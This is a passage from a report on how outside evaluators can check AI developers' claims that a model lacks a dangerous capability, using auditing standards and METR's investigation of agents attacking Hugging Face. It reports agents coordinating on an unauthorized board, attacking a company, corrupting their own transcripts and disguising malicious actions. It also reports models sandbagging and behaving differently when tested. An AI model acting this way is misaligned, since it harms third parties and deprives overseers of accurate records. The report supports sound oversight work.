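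The same arithmetic applies to AI claims. Suppose that 5 of 100 claims that a model can't do something are wrong, and that strong warning signs appear in 80% of the wrong claims and 20% of the sound ones. An evaluator who investigates every claim with strong signs will check 4 wrong claims and 19 sound ones. At three days per claim, this takes 69 days, or about 17 days for each wrong claim found. An evaluator who also investigates claims with weak signs might check all 5 wrong claims but also 57 sound ones. That adds 117 days, for a total of 186, to find one more wrong claim.

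If that claim concerned help with biological weapons, 117 days of work would be worth doing. But the evaluator may not have the time, and tired people make worse judgments. In a survey that Schaefer and Brazel summarize, 40% of auditors said their workload began to impair their judgment. Another survey found that time pressure and excessive documentation reduced skepticism, while reviews of the auditors' work increased it. The notes on contrary evidence should therefore be short. Frequent false alarms could also make readers ignore the evaluator and developers less willing to share information.

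An evaluator can limit the waste by ranking its doubts by how much each could change the score. In the invented case, a badly worded task could change the score by one, while a better harness raised it by seven, so the evaluator should check the harness first. It can stop when all the remaining doubts together could not plausibly raise the score to the threshold. It has to add them up because dismissing each doubt as too small would be another way of checking the estimate piece by piece.

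## Check AI tools and records supplied by the developer

An evaluator who weighs the evidence fairly can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer's records are incomplete or inaccurate. AI models also process much of this evidence before a person sees it, by grading tests and summarizing transcripts that are too long for people to read. The developer often supplies these models as well as the records.

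### How auditors treat a company's records and experts

The PCAOB's *AS 1105* requires auditors to test whether information produced by the company is accurate and complete, or to test the controls meant to keep it so. Asking the company's staff is not enough on its own, and auditors can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind.

Auditors need to test separately whether records are complete, because they can't find errors in records they never receive. The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) gives the example of an auditor who may miss errors or invented purchases by not checking that a company's list of newly bought assets is complete. In both 2021 and 2022, about 17% of the forms PCAOB inspectors use to first notify audit firms of faults cited insufficient testing of the accuracy and completeness of data and reports.

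An AI evaluator likewise has to check that the developer has handed over every transcript, and that the transcripts show what actually happened.

Under AS 1105, evidence is also generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company rather than from inside it, when the auditor obtains it directly rather than indirectly, and when it is an original rather than a copy or converted file. By these rules, a developer's summary of a transcript is weaker evidence than the transcript, and the transcript is weaker than a log the evaluator collected.

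Companies also use specialists, such as the experts who estimate an oil company's reserves. The PCAOB requires auditors to assess a specialist's knowledge, skill and ability, and whether the company can significantly affect the specialist's judgments, for example because it employs them. Auditors need more persuasive evidence when the specialist is less skilled, when the company has more influence, or when the audit conclusion depends heavily on the specialist's work. They must also evaluate the data, assumptions and methods the specialist used. The Center for Audit Quality's *Understanding the Auditing Requirements for Accounting Estimates and the Use of Specialists* (2020) tells managers to expect questions about a specialist's reputation and ties to the company.

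The PCAOB wrote these rules for people and firms, but an AI model that grades answers or reads transcripts does similar work. An evaluator can test the model's competence by checking how often it is right about this kind of material. Objectivity is a bigger problem because the developer trains the model, chooses the version and often writes the instructions, which gives it far more influence over the model than an oil company has over a geologist.

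### The records of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits, trying to work out what the agents did and why.

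The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, dates OpenAI set. Nearly all the transcripts were from July 7 or later. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that METR could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. METR could therefore read what the model had written but could not test an explanation by putting the model back in the same situation. METR also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset.

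OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how complete they were, METR took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR found the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with roughly 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity.

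OpenAI's selection of these transcripts was also a problem. When auditors choose items for a particular feature, the PCAOB does not let them project the results to the items they did not choose. In transcripts chosen for signs of an attack, most agents will probably look like attackers, even if many agents on the board never took part.

OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had, using a simple search for agents that had interacted with the main board. METR traced another 100 random messages. This time it found the exact action that wrote 93 of them, and the agent but not the action for six more. It could not trace the remaining message. (The rows of METR's table add up to 101, perhaps because it counted one message twice.)

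This was a good test because the board and the transcripts are separate records of the same events. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. That is a reasonable best estimate, but tracing 99 of 100 messages is also compatible with a true share of about 95%, at 95% confidence. METR estimated that it could see only slightly over 90% of the activity because many transcripts had gaps or ended early. The test also can't detect agents that read the board without posting, or messages sent elsewhere. METR searched for other channels and found some, but thought they carried a small minority of the communication.

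METR learned only on its third visit, from the larger dataset, that agents had made some of the transcripts unreliable. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that did not show what had happened. All the cases METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones, and its scan had missed several cases that it found by other means. METR also learned on this visit that a term it had taken for a project phase was an agent's name.

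The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent had seen a clock. To test the method, METR hid known times and predicted them from the surrounding ones. Across about 139,000 predictions, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. But the test drew disproportionately on parts of the transcripts with many known times, and the worst prediction was about nine hours off. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and METR's estimates were within a few minutes of them. The estimates are accurate enough to show how the incident developed from day to day, but they can't reliably show which of two agents acted first if they acted a minute apart.

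### When the developer's model reads the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would take about 50 hours to read one million tokens, which is roughly 750,000 words. METR therefore left most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR used roughly $400,000 in free credits, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

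Sol would be a questionable specialist by the PCAOB's criteria. OpenAI had trained it, and about 5% of the agents involved in the incident were copies of Sol. METR also found that its judgment was significantly worse than a human researcher's. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR did not notice some of these mistakes for some time.

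METR also caught a summary that did not make clear that an agent in the incident had done something plainly malicious and disguised it. METR had a second analysis agent review the behavior, and that agent suggested the first might have made it sound too serious. METR saw no sign that either analysis agent was lying. It found that Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so a second copy of Sol was a poor check on the first.

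This tendency matters most when the analysis agents report finding nothing. If they report a harmful action, a person can read the passage and check. But METR also reported that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding their actions from people, a finding that depends on Sol recognizing such reasoning across about 1,300 transcripts. METR warns that Sol may have made the agents look less deceptive than they were. METR also could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled it, and was not confident it would have noticed.

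Using Sol was still reasonable, because three people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. METR also adjusted its conclusions to account for some of the tool's weaknesses. For example, when its classifier could not reliably separate two categories of activity, METR merged them instead of publishing separate figures.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a review by the company's own model, Claude. Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes. Claude began by pointing out its conflict of interest, then called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful. It also made three criticisms,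 including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports." Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair.

An outside evaluator should give Claude's praise little weight, because Anthropic trained Claude and chose what it could read. Claude's criticisms are more useful, since they go against Anthropic's interests and an outsider can follow them up by asking for the records behind the section Claude found too reassuring. But the review took only 24 minutes, and its three criticisms don't rule out other problems.

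### The tested model as a source of error

The model under test can also distort the evidence, because its behavior and written reasoning make up much of the transcript. AS 1105 warns auditors that people may do a job differently when someone is watching. OpenAI uses the term "evaluation awareness" for the equivalent in AI, when a model notices, or seems to notice, that someone is testing it and may change its behavior as a result. An aware model may sandbag, but it may also try its best or behave unusually well.

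Apollo Research found in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that GPT-5 would sandbag in tests, underperforming to avoid having capabilities removed.

Apollo's later test of GPT-5.5, mentioned earlier, found almost no behavioral sign of sandbagging, but the result is hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that in the most informative part, the model answered 99.6% of the questions correctly despite an incentive to score below 50%. It scored 100% on two other sets of questions, with and without an incentive to do badly. The 52% of samples with moderate or stronger signs of awareness came from the most informative part, where the model sometimes called the task a "sandbagging/deception eval." None of the samples in the comparison condition, which had no incentive to score below 50%, showed such signs.

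The difference between 52% and zero suggests that the incentive itself revealed the test. GPT-5.5 may have answered correctly because it doesn't sandbag, or because it realized that Apollo was testing for sandbagging. Even if all the wrong answers came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, the model was right in about 99.2% of those samples. It therefore seems to have answered honestly even when it didn't mention a test. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't sandbag, because it may have suspected a test without writing so.

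Models can be aware of a test without mentioning it. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model expressed awareness in 0.8%. An evaluator who reads only the written reasoning could miss most of this awareness.

Awareness of being tested can also change what a model does. When Apollo and OpenAI removed reasoning about being tested from OpenAI's o3, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. These experiments measured misconduct rather than ability, so they don't show that awareness lowers capability scores. Both required access to edit the model's reasoning, which evaluators rarely get. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from the greater access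 it asks developers for, but its argument is sound, because evaluators can't repeat either experiment with ordinary access to the model.

An evaluator with access only to the reasoning can still look for signs that the model suspected a test in the real capability tests, where such signs matter most for an inability claim. The evaluator should compare attempts at the same task that do and don't mention a test, because models might suspect a test more often when a task is hard or dangerous. If the model fails more often when it mentions a test, the evaluator should change the details that gave the test away and run it again. Similar success rates are only mildly reassuring, since the model may have suspected a test without mentioning it. OpenAI recommends reviewing samples for sandbagging and similar problems in every assessment.

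### Check the records first

The evaluator should check that the records are complete and genuine before using an AI model to analyze them. In the invented hacking case, the developer reported that its model failed 62 of 100 tasks, with five attempts at each, so there should be 310 transcripts of failed attempts.

The evaluator should first check that the number of transcripts matches the number of attempts. Suppose the developer supplies 300 transcripts, but its billing records show 310 attempts. The missing ten could belong to two tasks or be spread over ten, so the evaluator should ask for them before drawing a sample. Ideally, the evaluator should compare the transcripts with a record that another system produced, as METR did with the message board. This check misses any attempt absent from both records, and matching counts don't show that the contents are accurate.

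The evaluator should next obtain the raw logs, including records of network traffic, tool calls and payments, preferably from systems that the tested model could not change. The evaluator should ask who extracted the logs and what they removed, and compare a few entries with the transcripts. It also matters whether anyone collected network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them, since problems in the logs go unnoticed if nobody reads them. The Office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress asked Anthropic both questions in a letter about its evaluation environments.

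Raw logs still miss events that no system recorded. The Next Web reports that this happened during the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters. The setting that turned off blocking for some of its traffic also turned off logging, so none of that traffic reached the review process. An evaluator who checked only the review logs would have found no sign of the gap. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and could examine them later.

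### Then check the AI reader

Suppose the developer finds the ten missing transcripts, and the evaluator uses the developer's model to read all 310 and identify attempts spoiled by a refusal or a broken tool. The AI reader flags 30 attempts as spoiled and classifies the other 280 as genuine failures.

The evaluator now checks these verdicts by hand. It reads all 30 flagged attempts and agrees that 27 were spoiled. It also reads a random sample of 60 from the other 280 attempts and finds that six were spoiled.

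| AI reader's verdict | Attempts | Read by hand | Spoiled, according to people | Estimated total spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled | 30 | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Genuine failure | 280 | 60 | 6 | 28 |
| All | 310 | 90 | 33 | 55 |

Six of the 60 attempts sampled were spoiled, or 10%, which suggests that the AI reader missed about 28 of the 280. It caught 27, only about half of the estimated total of 55. Because the sample is small, the number it missed could be anywhere from roughly 11 to 57 (95% confidence interval). The evaluator should rerun the 33 attempts known to be spoiled and read the remaining 220 transcripts, or at least a larger sample of them.

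If the evaluator had read only the flagged transcripts, the AI reader would have looked excellent, because 27 of the 30 were correct. Anthropic may have had this problem when it reviewed about 133 million exchanges from the period when the filters were off. According to The Next Web, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Staff read the 62 that came from neither Anthropic's own teams nor deliberate safety testing, plus 30 random transcripts from the safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse. The article does not mention anyone reading unflagged exchanges, which would have been necessary to measure how much Sonnet 5 missed.

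However, reading by hand is a poor way to find rare events. If people read 3,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing harmful, up to 0.1% of the rest, or about 133,000 exchanges, could still be harmful. Small samples can miss fairly common problems too. On its first visit to OpenAI, METR ran some scans on only 10 to 30 transcripts. If 7% of all transcripts have a problem, a random sample of 10 will contain none of them about 48% of the time, and a sample of 30 about 11% of the time. People can also mistake a false entry for a genuine one. When transcripts are very long, evaluators have to sample passages and may miss behavior that makes sense only over a whole run.

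The evaluator can test for rare problems by inserting known cases. For example, the evaluator could break a tool on purpose in 20 extra attempts, mix their transcripts with the others and count how many of the 20 the AI reader flags. If it flags 15, it has caught 75% of the planted cases but only about half of the real ones, probably because the planted ones were more obvious. This test covers only problems the evaluator thought of. The AI reader might also recognize the planted cases as a test and read them more carefully.

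The evaluator should then rerun the analysis with another developer's model. METR used only OpenAI models for the analyses it describes, so it could not tell which findings depended on tendencies those models shared. In the invented case, another company's model flags four of the six spoiled attempts in the sample that the first model missed. Using both models would therefore catch more, but both missed two that people found. As the research on AI judges showed, models from different companies often make the same mistakes. If a developer refuses to let confidential transcripts leave its premises, the evaluator could run another company's open-weight model on the developer's machines, though that model may be worse at analyzing transcripts.

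Finally, the evaluation should report the disagreement rates in both directions. In the example, the AI reader agreed with people on an estimated 279 of the 310 attempts, or 90%. Reporting only this figure would be misleading, because the tool missed half of the spoiled attempts. Readers also need to know that people rejected 3 of the 30 flagged attempts and found 6 spoiled ones among the 60 unflagged attempts they read.

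The evaluator should also say how it settled the disagreements. When two sources conflict, the PCAOB requires auditors to do whatever work is needed to resolve the conflict and to consider whether it affects other parts of the audit. For example, if the AI reader overlooks broken tools in hacking transcripts, the evaluator should also check the AI reader's work on the biology tests. Disagreement rates can't reveal mistakes that every reader shares. If a transcript falsely shows that a tool worked, both models and the person checking them may agree that the attempt was a genuine failure.

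## Set the terms of access, payment and publication

Many of the gaps in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident came from its arrangement with OpenAI, which chose the dates and supplied each dataset only on request. An evaluator can negotiate such limits or turn the job down before the work starts, but if it runs into them halfway through, it can do little except report them.

The terms can decide the result. In the invented hacking case, the evaluator found that the model could solve 52 to 56 of the 100 tasks, above the threshold of 50. If the contract had limited the evaluator to the budget named in the developer's claim, 20 million tokens per task, the model would have solved 47 tasks in the evaluator's better harness. The evaluator would then have had to report that its tests supported the claim.

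### What to agree before work starts

| Term | What to settle | Dependence it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | The checkpoint, a version that doesn't refuse, visible reasoning, fine-tuning, any harness | On the developer's elicitation |
| Information | All transcripts, rejected tests, incident records, interviews with staff | On the developer's selection of evidence |
| Time | A period that starts when the access works, with an extension for close results | On the release schedule |
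| Scope | The right to follow up unexpected findings | On the developer's choice of questions |
| Payment | A fee fixed in advance, preferably from someone other than the developer | On pleasing the developer to earn a living |
| Appointment and dismissal | Who chooses the evaluator, for how long, and who can end the work | On the hope of being rehired |
| Redaction | A closed list of what the developer may remove, and the right to describe the gaps | On the developer's version of the evidence |
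| Publication | A date after which the evaluator may publish without approval | On the developer's consent to bad news |

Vague wording does the most harm in the clause on model access. Charnock and colleagues cite AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated." A developer and an evaluator could easily disagree about what is sufficient, so the contract should list each item in the table. It should include fine-tuning whenever real attackers could fine-tune the model. It should also set the rate limits, because a low limit can leave the evaluator with too few runs for a statistically significant result.

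Evaluators usually get days rather than weeks. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the period starts on a fixed date, the evaluator also loses time whenever the developer is slow to repair broken access. The contract in the invented case might add ten business days if any valid score comes within five tasks of the threshold. The score of 47 would have triggered this extension.

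*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should define their own measures and adjust the scope as problems emerge, instead of only validating what the company has chosen. METR lacked this freedom in the gpt-oss review, which left the validity of OpenAI's thresholds out of scope. A developer may reasonably worry about an open-ended investigation, so the contract can cap the total hours and still let the evaluator spend, say, a fifth of them on its own questions.

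Free tokens are also a form of payment, and an evaluator that accepts them depends on the developer's goodwill to do its work. For an ordinary capability test, the evaluator could avoid this by buying its own tokens, since 1,000 hacking runs cost about $10,000. But few nonprofits could have bought the $400,000 of credits that METR used to study the Hugging Face incident. When an evaluator can't avoid using free tokens, the developer should commit the full amount at the start so that it can't cut off the supply after an unwelcome finding.

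An evaluator who hopes to be hired again has a reason to go easy on the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend standardized terms that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. Appointing evaluators for a fixed term that covers several models would also help, as would a requirement to publish the reason for dismissing one early. US securities rules already require listed companies to disclose when they dismiss their financial auditor and any recent disagreements with that auditor.

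Developers also have good reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator with detailed outputs may be able to work out a model's size and design, and that one who works for several developers could carry knowledge between them. Attackers also target evaluators. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. To get deeper access, an evaluator can offer safeguards such as reading documents only on the developer's premises, using accounts that expire, and letting the developer log which files it opens. However, the developer can also tell from the log what the evaluator suspects.

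### Access levels and assurance levels

The parties can describe what they have agreed using terms from two frameworks published in January 2026. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access that an evaluator can receive. They believe the levels match three phrases the EU's code of practice uses to explain "appropriate" access.

| Access level | Model access | Information | Where it might suit | Phrase in the EU code |
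|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes with the reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as the probability of each possible next token | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box: all internals, and the right to fine-tune | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | "more innovative" |

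Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much a reader can conclude from an audit.

| Assurance level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of a particular system that relies heavily on the company's information | The peak of current practice, and the suggested baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and attention to risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
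| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a fuller range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

More access doesn't always bring more assurance. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator full white-box access to a checkpoint, but the evaluator takes the developer's word that this is the version being sold. The evaluator has the deepest model access on the first scale but is near the bottom of the second, because one false statement by the developer could make the evaluator's work irrelevant. The access levels also combine model access with information, and an evaluator may need much more of one than the other. For example, an evaluator studying how much AI speeds up a company's research needs interviews and internal records far more than access to the model's internals.

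Black-box access can support much of the testing of an inability claim if it includes the model's reasoning and a version that doesn't refuse. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with this access can better estimate the upper limits of dangerous capabilities. But their scheme counts fine-tuning as white-box access, so an evaluator would need part of AL3 to test a claim about an open-weight model that attackers can retrain. If the developer offers only AL1 for such a model, the evaluator will be testing what weaker attackers could do than those the claim has to cover.

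*Frontier AI Auditing*, which staff of METR and Apollo Research helped to write, puts the best of the work they do at the lowest of four levels.

### How METR's terms changed

METR's published reviews show how much the terms of access and publication changed in about a year. In the 2025 gpt-oss review, OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, and METR then received additional unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation.

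In its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also received a draft of Anthropic's internal review of the report and answers to more than two dozen questions. This access let METR judge whether the removed passages mattered to the argument, which public readers could not do.

Around the same time, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each developer gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. METR added that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the four had redacted anything important to its conclusions. An evaluator that applies one process to four developers depends less on each of them, and a developer that refuses what the other three have accepted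 will have to explain why.

METR also began testing developers' defenses from the inside. In March one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI in October, which it carried out with Redwood Research.

Jurkovic and colleagues write that Anthropic could have blocked the review of misalignment risk that METR published on October 20, or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The review called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," so this veto didn't keep out strong criticism. Published reviews are a poor guide to what vetoes do in general, though, because a blocked review never appears and an evaluator may soften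 a draft to avoid being blocked.

Jurkovic and colleagues started their review under older terms. Five days before it came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced new terms, under which a METR team had begun to receive continuing access like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in September that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators such access. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

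Anthropic supplied six METR employees with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that they can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's conclusions, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but EconoTimes reports that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

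Embedded evaluators can find records they wouldn't have known to ask for. At OpenAI, METR learned only on its third visit that some transcripts were unreliable, and a team with its own access to the systems might have noticed much sooner. But people who share an office with the staff they are assessing may come to trust them, and Griffith found that auditors discounted a specialist's caveats when they considered the client credible. Rotating the evaluators and having a colleague who has never worked there read the draft would reduce this risk at little cost.

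### What Anthropic redacted

METR's assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, published on November 5, shows how much a company can remove even without a veto. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster.

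The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, which covers nearly everything new to readers in an assessment based on internal records. In return, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It wrote that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the information.

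Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, then wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask about the missing evidence. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the omitted information was highly commercially sensitive and that the company could not give it or the unredacted report to the committee. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

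Anthropic's reason is plausible. A detailed account of what sped up its research could help competitors do the same, and Anthropic has been urging the industry to slow down. But this is mainly a reason not to publish the evidence, and a weaker reason not to show it in confidence to a few people outside the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. A parliamentary committee may be a poor place for trade secrets, but the UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, could read the full report and state publicly whether the redactions change its meaning.

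An evaluator can ask for better redaction terms at the start. The terms could require the developer to list the categories of information it may remove, such as training methods and computing budgets, and to leave everything else in. The evaluator could also reserve the right to state whether the redacted evidence supports the developer's safety claim. From a sentence such as "four of the seven redacted indicators suggested a speedup above two", readers would learn almost nothing about methods, but they would learn whether the published evidence was more reassuring than the full evidence.

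### The dispute over METR's independence

Good terms do little if the evaluator is reluctant to enforce them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a newsletter article responding to Amodei's proposal, Gyges (2026) argues that METR cannot be such a check. Amodei had cited the precedent of bank regulators, who sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Gyges objects that those supervisors work for the government and have its powers behind them.

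Gyges considers personal ties the most serious objection. METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies," and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it were held to the independence rules for accountants.

Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands.

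METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts their tokens, which are worth a great deal. Gyges also traces an indirect link between Anthropic and METR through Coefficient Giving, a major funder of nonprofit work on AI. Coefficient Giving's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects there was an understanding that the money would reach METR, but concedes that this can't be proved.

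Finally, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Gyges ranks this objection last, though it may be the hardest to answer.

METR and Anthropic have publicly addressed some of these points, though not in direct reply to Gyges. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for the acceleration assessment and used the free tokens mostly for data analysis. In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. If that total includes the RAND money, the RAND share is about 14%. But the objection is about how many of METR's donors also hold a stake in Anthropic, which the total doesn't show. METR also claims less authority than Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors implies, since it warned the public not to treat its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as robust oversight.

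Anthropic says evaluators need to be independent, which means they shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But the METR team works in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment and partly with its tokens, which is a form of operational dependence. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Having several evaluators would partly answer Gyges, provided that more than one examines the same claim.

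In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a different worry about embedded evaluation. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because developers don't make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and the field has no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. If she is right, an accounting firm with no ties to Anthropic would be more independent than METR but would have no standard to audit against. Her call for transparency became more relevant six weeks later, when METR published an assessment without most of its best evidence.

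Gyges is right that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has, and mostly right about METR's size. The acceleration assessment took roughly 27 weeks of one person's work, which is a serious effort on one question but could not cover a whole company. The record gives less support to the claim that METR's ties make its work worthless. METR found holes in Anthropic's internal monitoring, judged its risk report inadequate, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own early-warning threshold. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would hardly have published these findings. But Anthropic tolerated them all, and none stopped a release. We can't tell from the record what METR would do if a finding threatened a friend's career or its own access, and independence rules exist for such cases.

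### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

Economists have tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they check. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories had to hire and pay an outside auditor to measure their emissions each year. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to try another system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to the new system, and the rest kept the old one.

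In the other group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians went back to a random sample of the factories and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The repeat measurements put the true share at 59%, so the auditors had missed at least 52 of every 59 violations. Their readings also clustered just under the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

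Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and far fewer of their readings fell just below it. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully for the factories that had not chosen them, so the difference can't come only from hiring more honest or skilled people. The factories responded by polluting less, and the worst polluters cut their emissions the most.

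The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. A reform that copied only the random assignment might achieve much less.

### What could carry over to AI

Central payment should carry over most easily, because it doesn't require a large supply of evaluators. Developers could pay into a fund according to their size, and an independent body could pay evaluators a fixed fee whatever they found. The fund could also buy tokens, which would address part of Gyges's objection. But METR probably depends on developers more for access than for money, and a central fund wouldn't stop a developer from withdrawing access.

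Random assignment requires a pool of qualified evaluators. Suppose only three organizations are qualified to test hacking skills, and one is ruled out because it wrote the developer's test tasks. A random choice between the other two is still useful, because the developer can't pick the more lenient one every time. But if the developer may reject one evaluator without giving a reason, it can choose after all. Evaluators also specialize, so a draw that sends a biology team to test hacking would produce a weak test and a reassuring result. A body could instead let the developer appoint the main evaluator, and randomly assign only a second one to review part of the work. That review would take only a few days, so a small field could staff it more easily.

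Cooling-off periods are harder to introduce in a small field. Many of the people who know how to elicit a frontier model's best performance learned to do so at a developer, so a two-year wait would exclude some of the strongest candidates. A narrower rule could bar people only from assessing a former employer, or a team where they have close friends or a partner.

Repeat checks are in one respect easier in AI than in Gujarat, because a saved checkpoint stays the same while a factory's emissions change from day to day. A second team could rerun a random 20 of the 100 hacking tasks months later, and would probably find out if the first evaluator had misreported its results.

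But nobody can measure the true limit of a model's ability the way the technicians in Gujarat could measure true emissions. The second team should therefore use a different harness on at least some tasks, so that it doesn't repeat the first team's mistakes. The accuracy bonus would also need to change, so that an evaluator could earn it when no later team with the same budget and tools gets a much higher valid score. This would reward strong elicitation, whereas a bonus for matching the developer's figure would discourage it.

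### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules on elicitation. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and signing the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is one way to show compliance. Signatories commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that minimizes the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, including sandbagging. They must at least match the elicitation skills of the relevant attackers and the tools and scaffolding that people are likely to use with the model. In the invented hacking case, a signatory could hardly defend a limit of 20 million tokens if attackers could afford 40 million.

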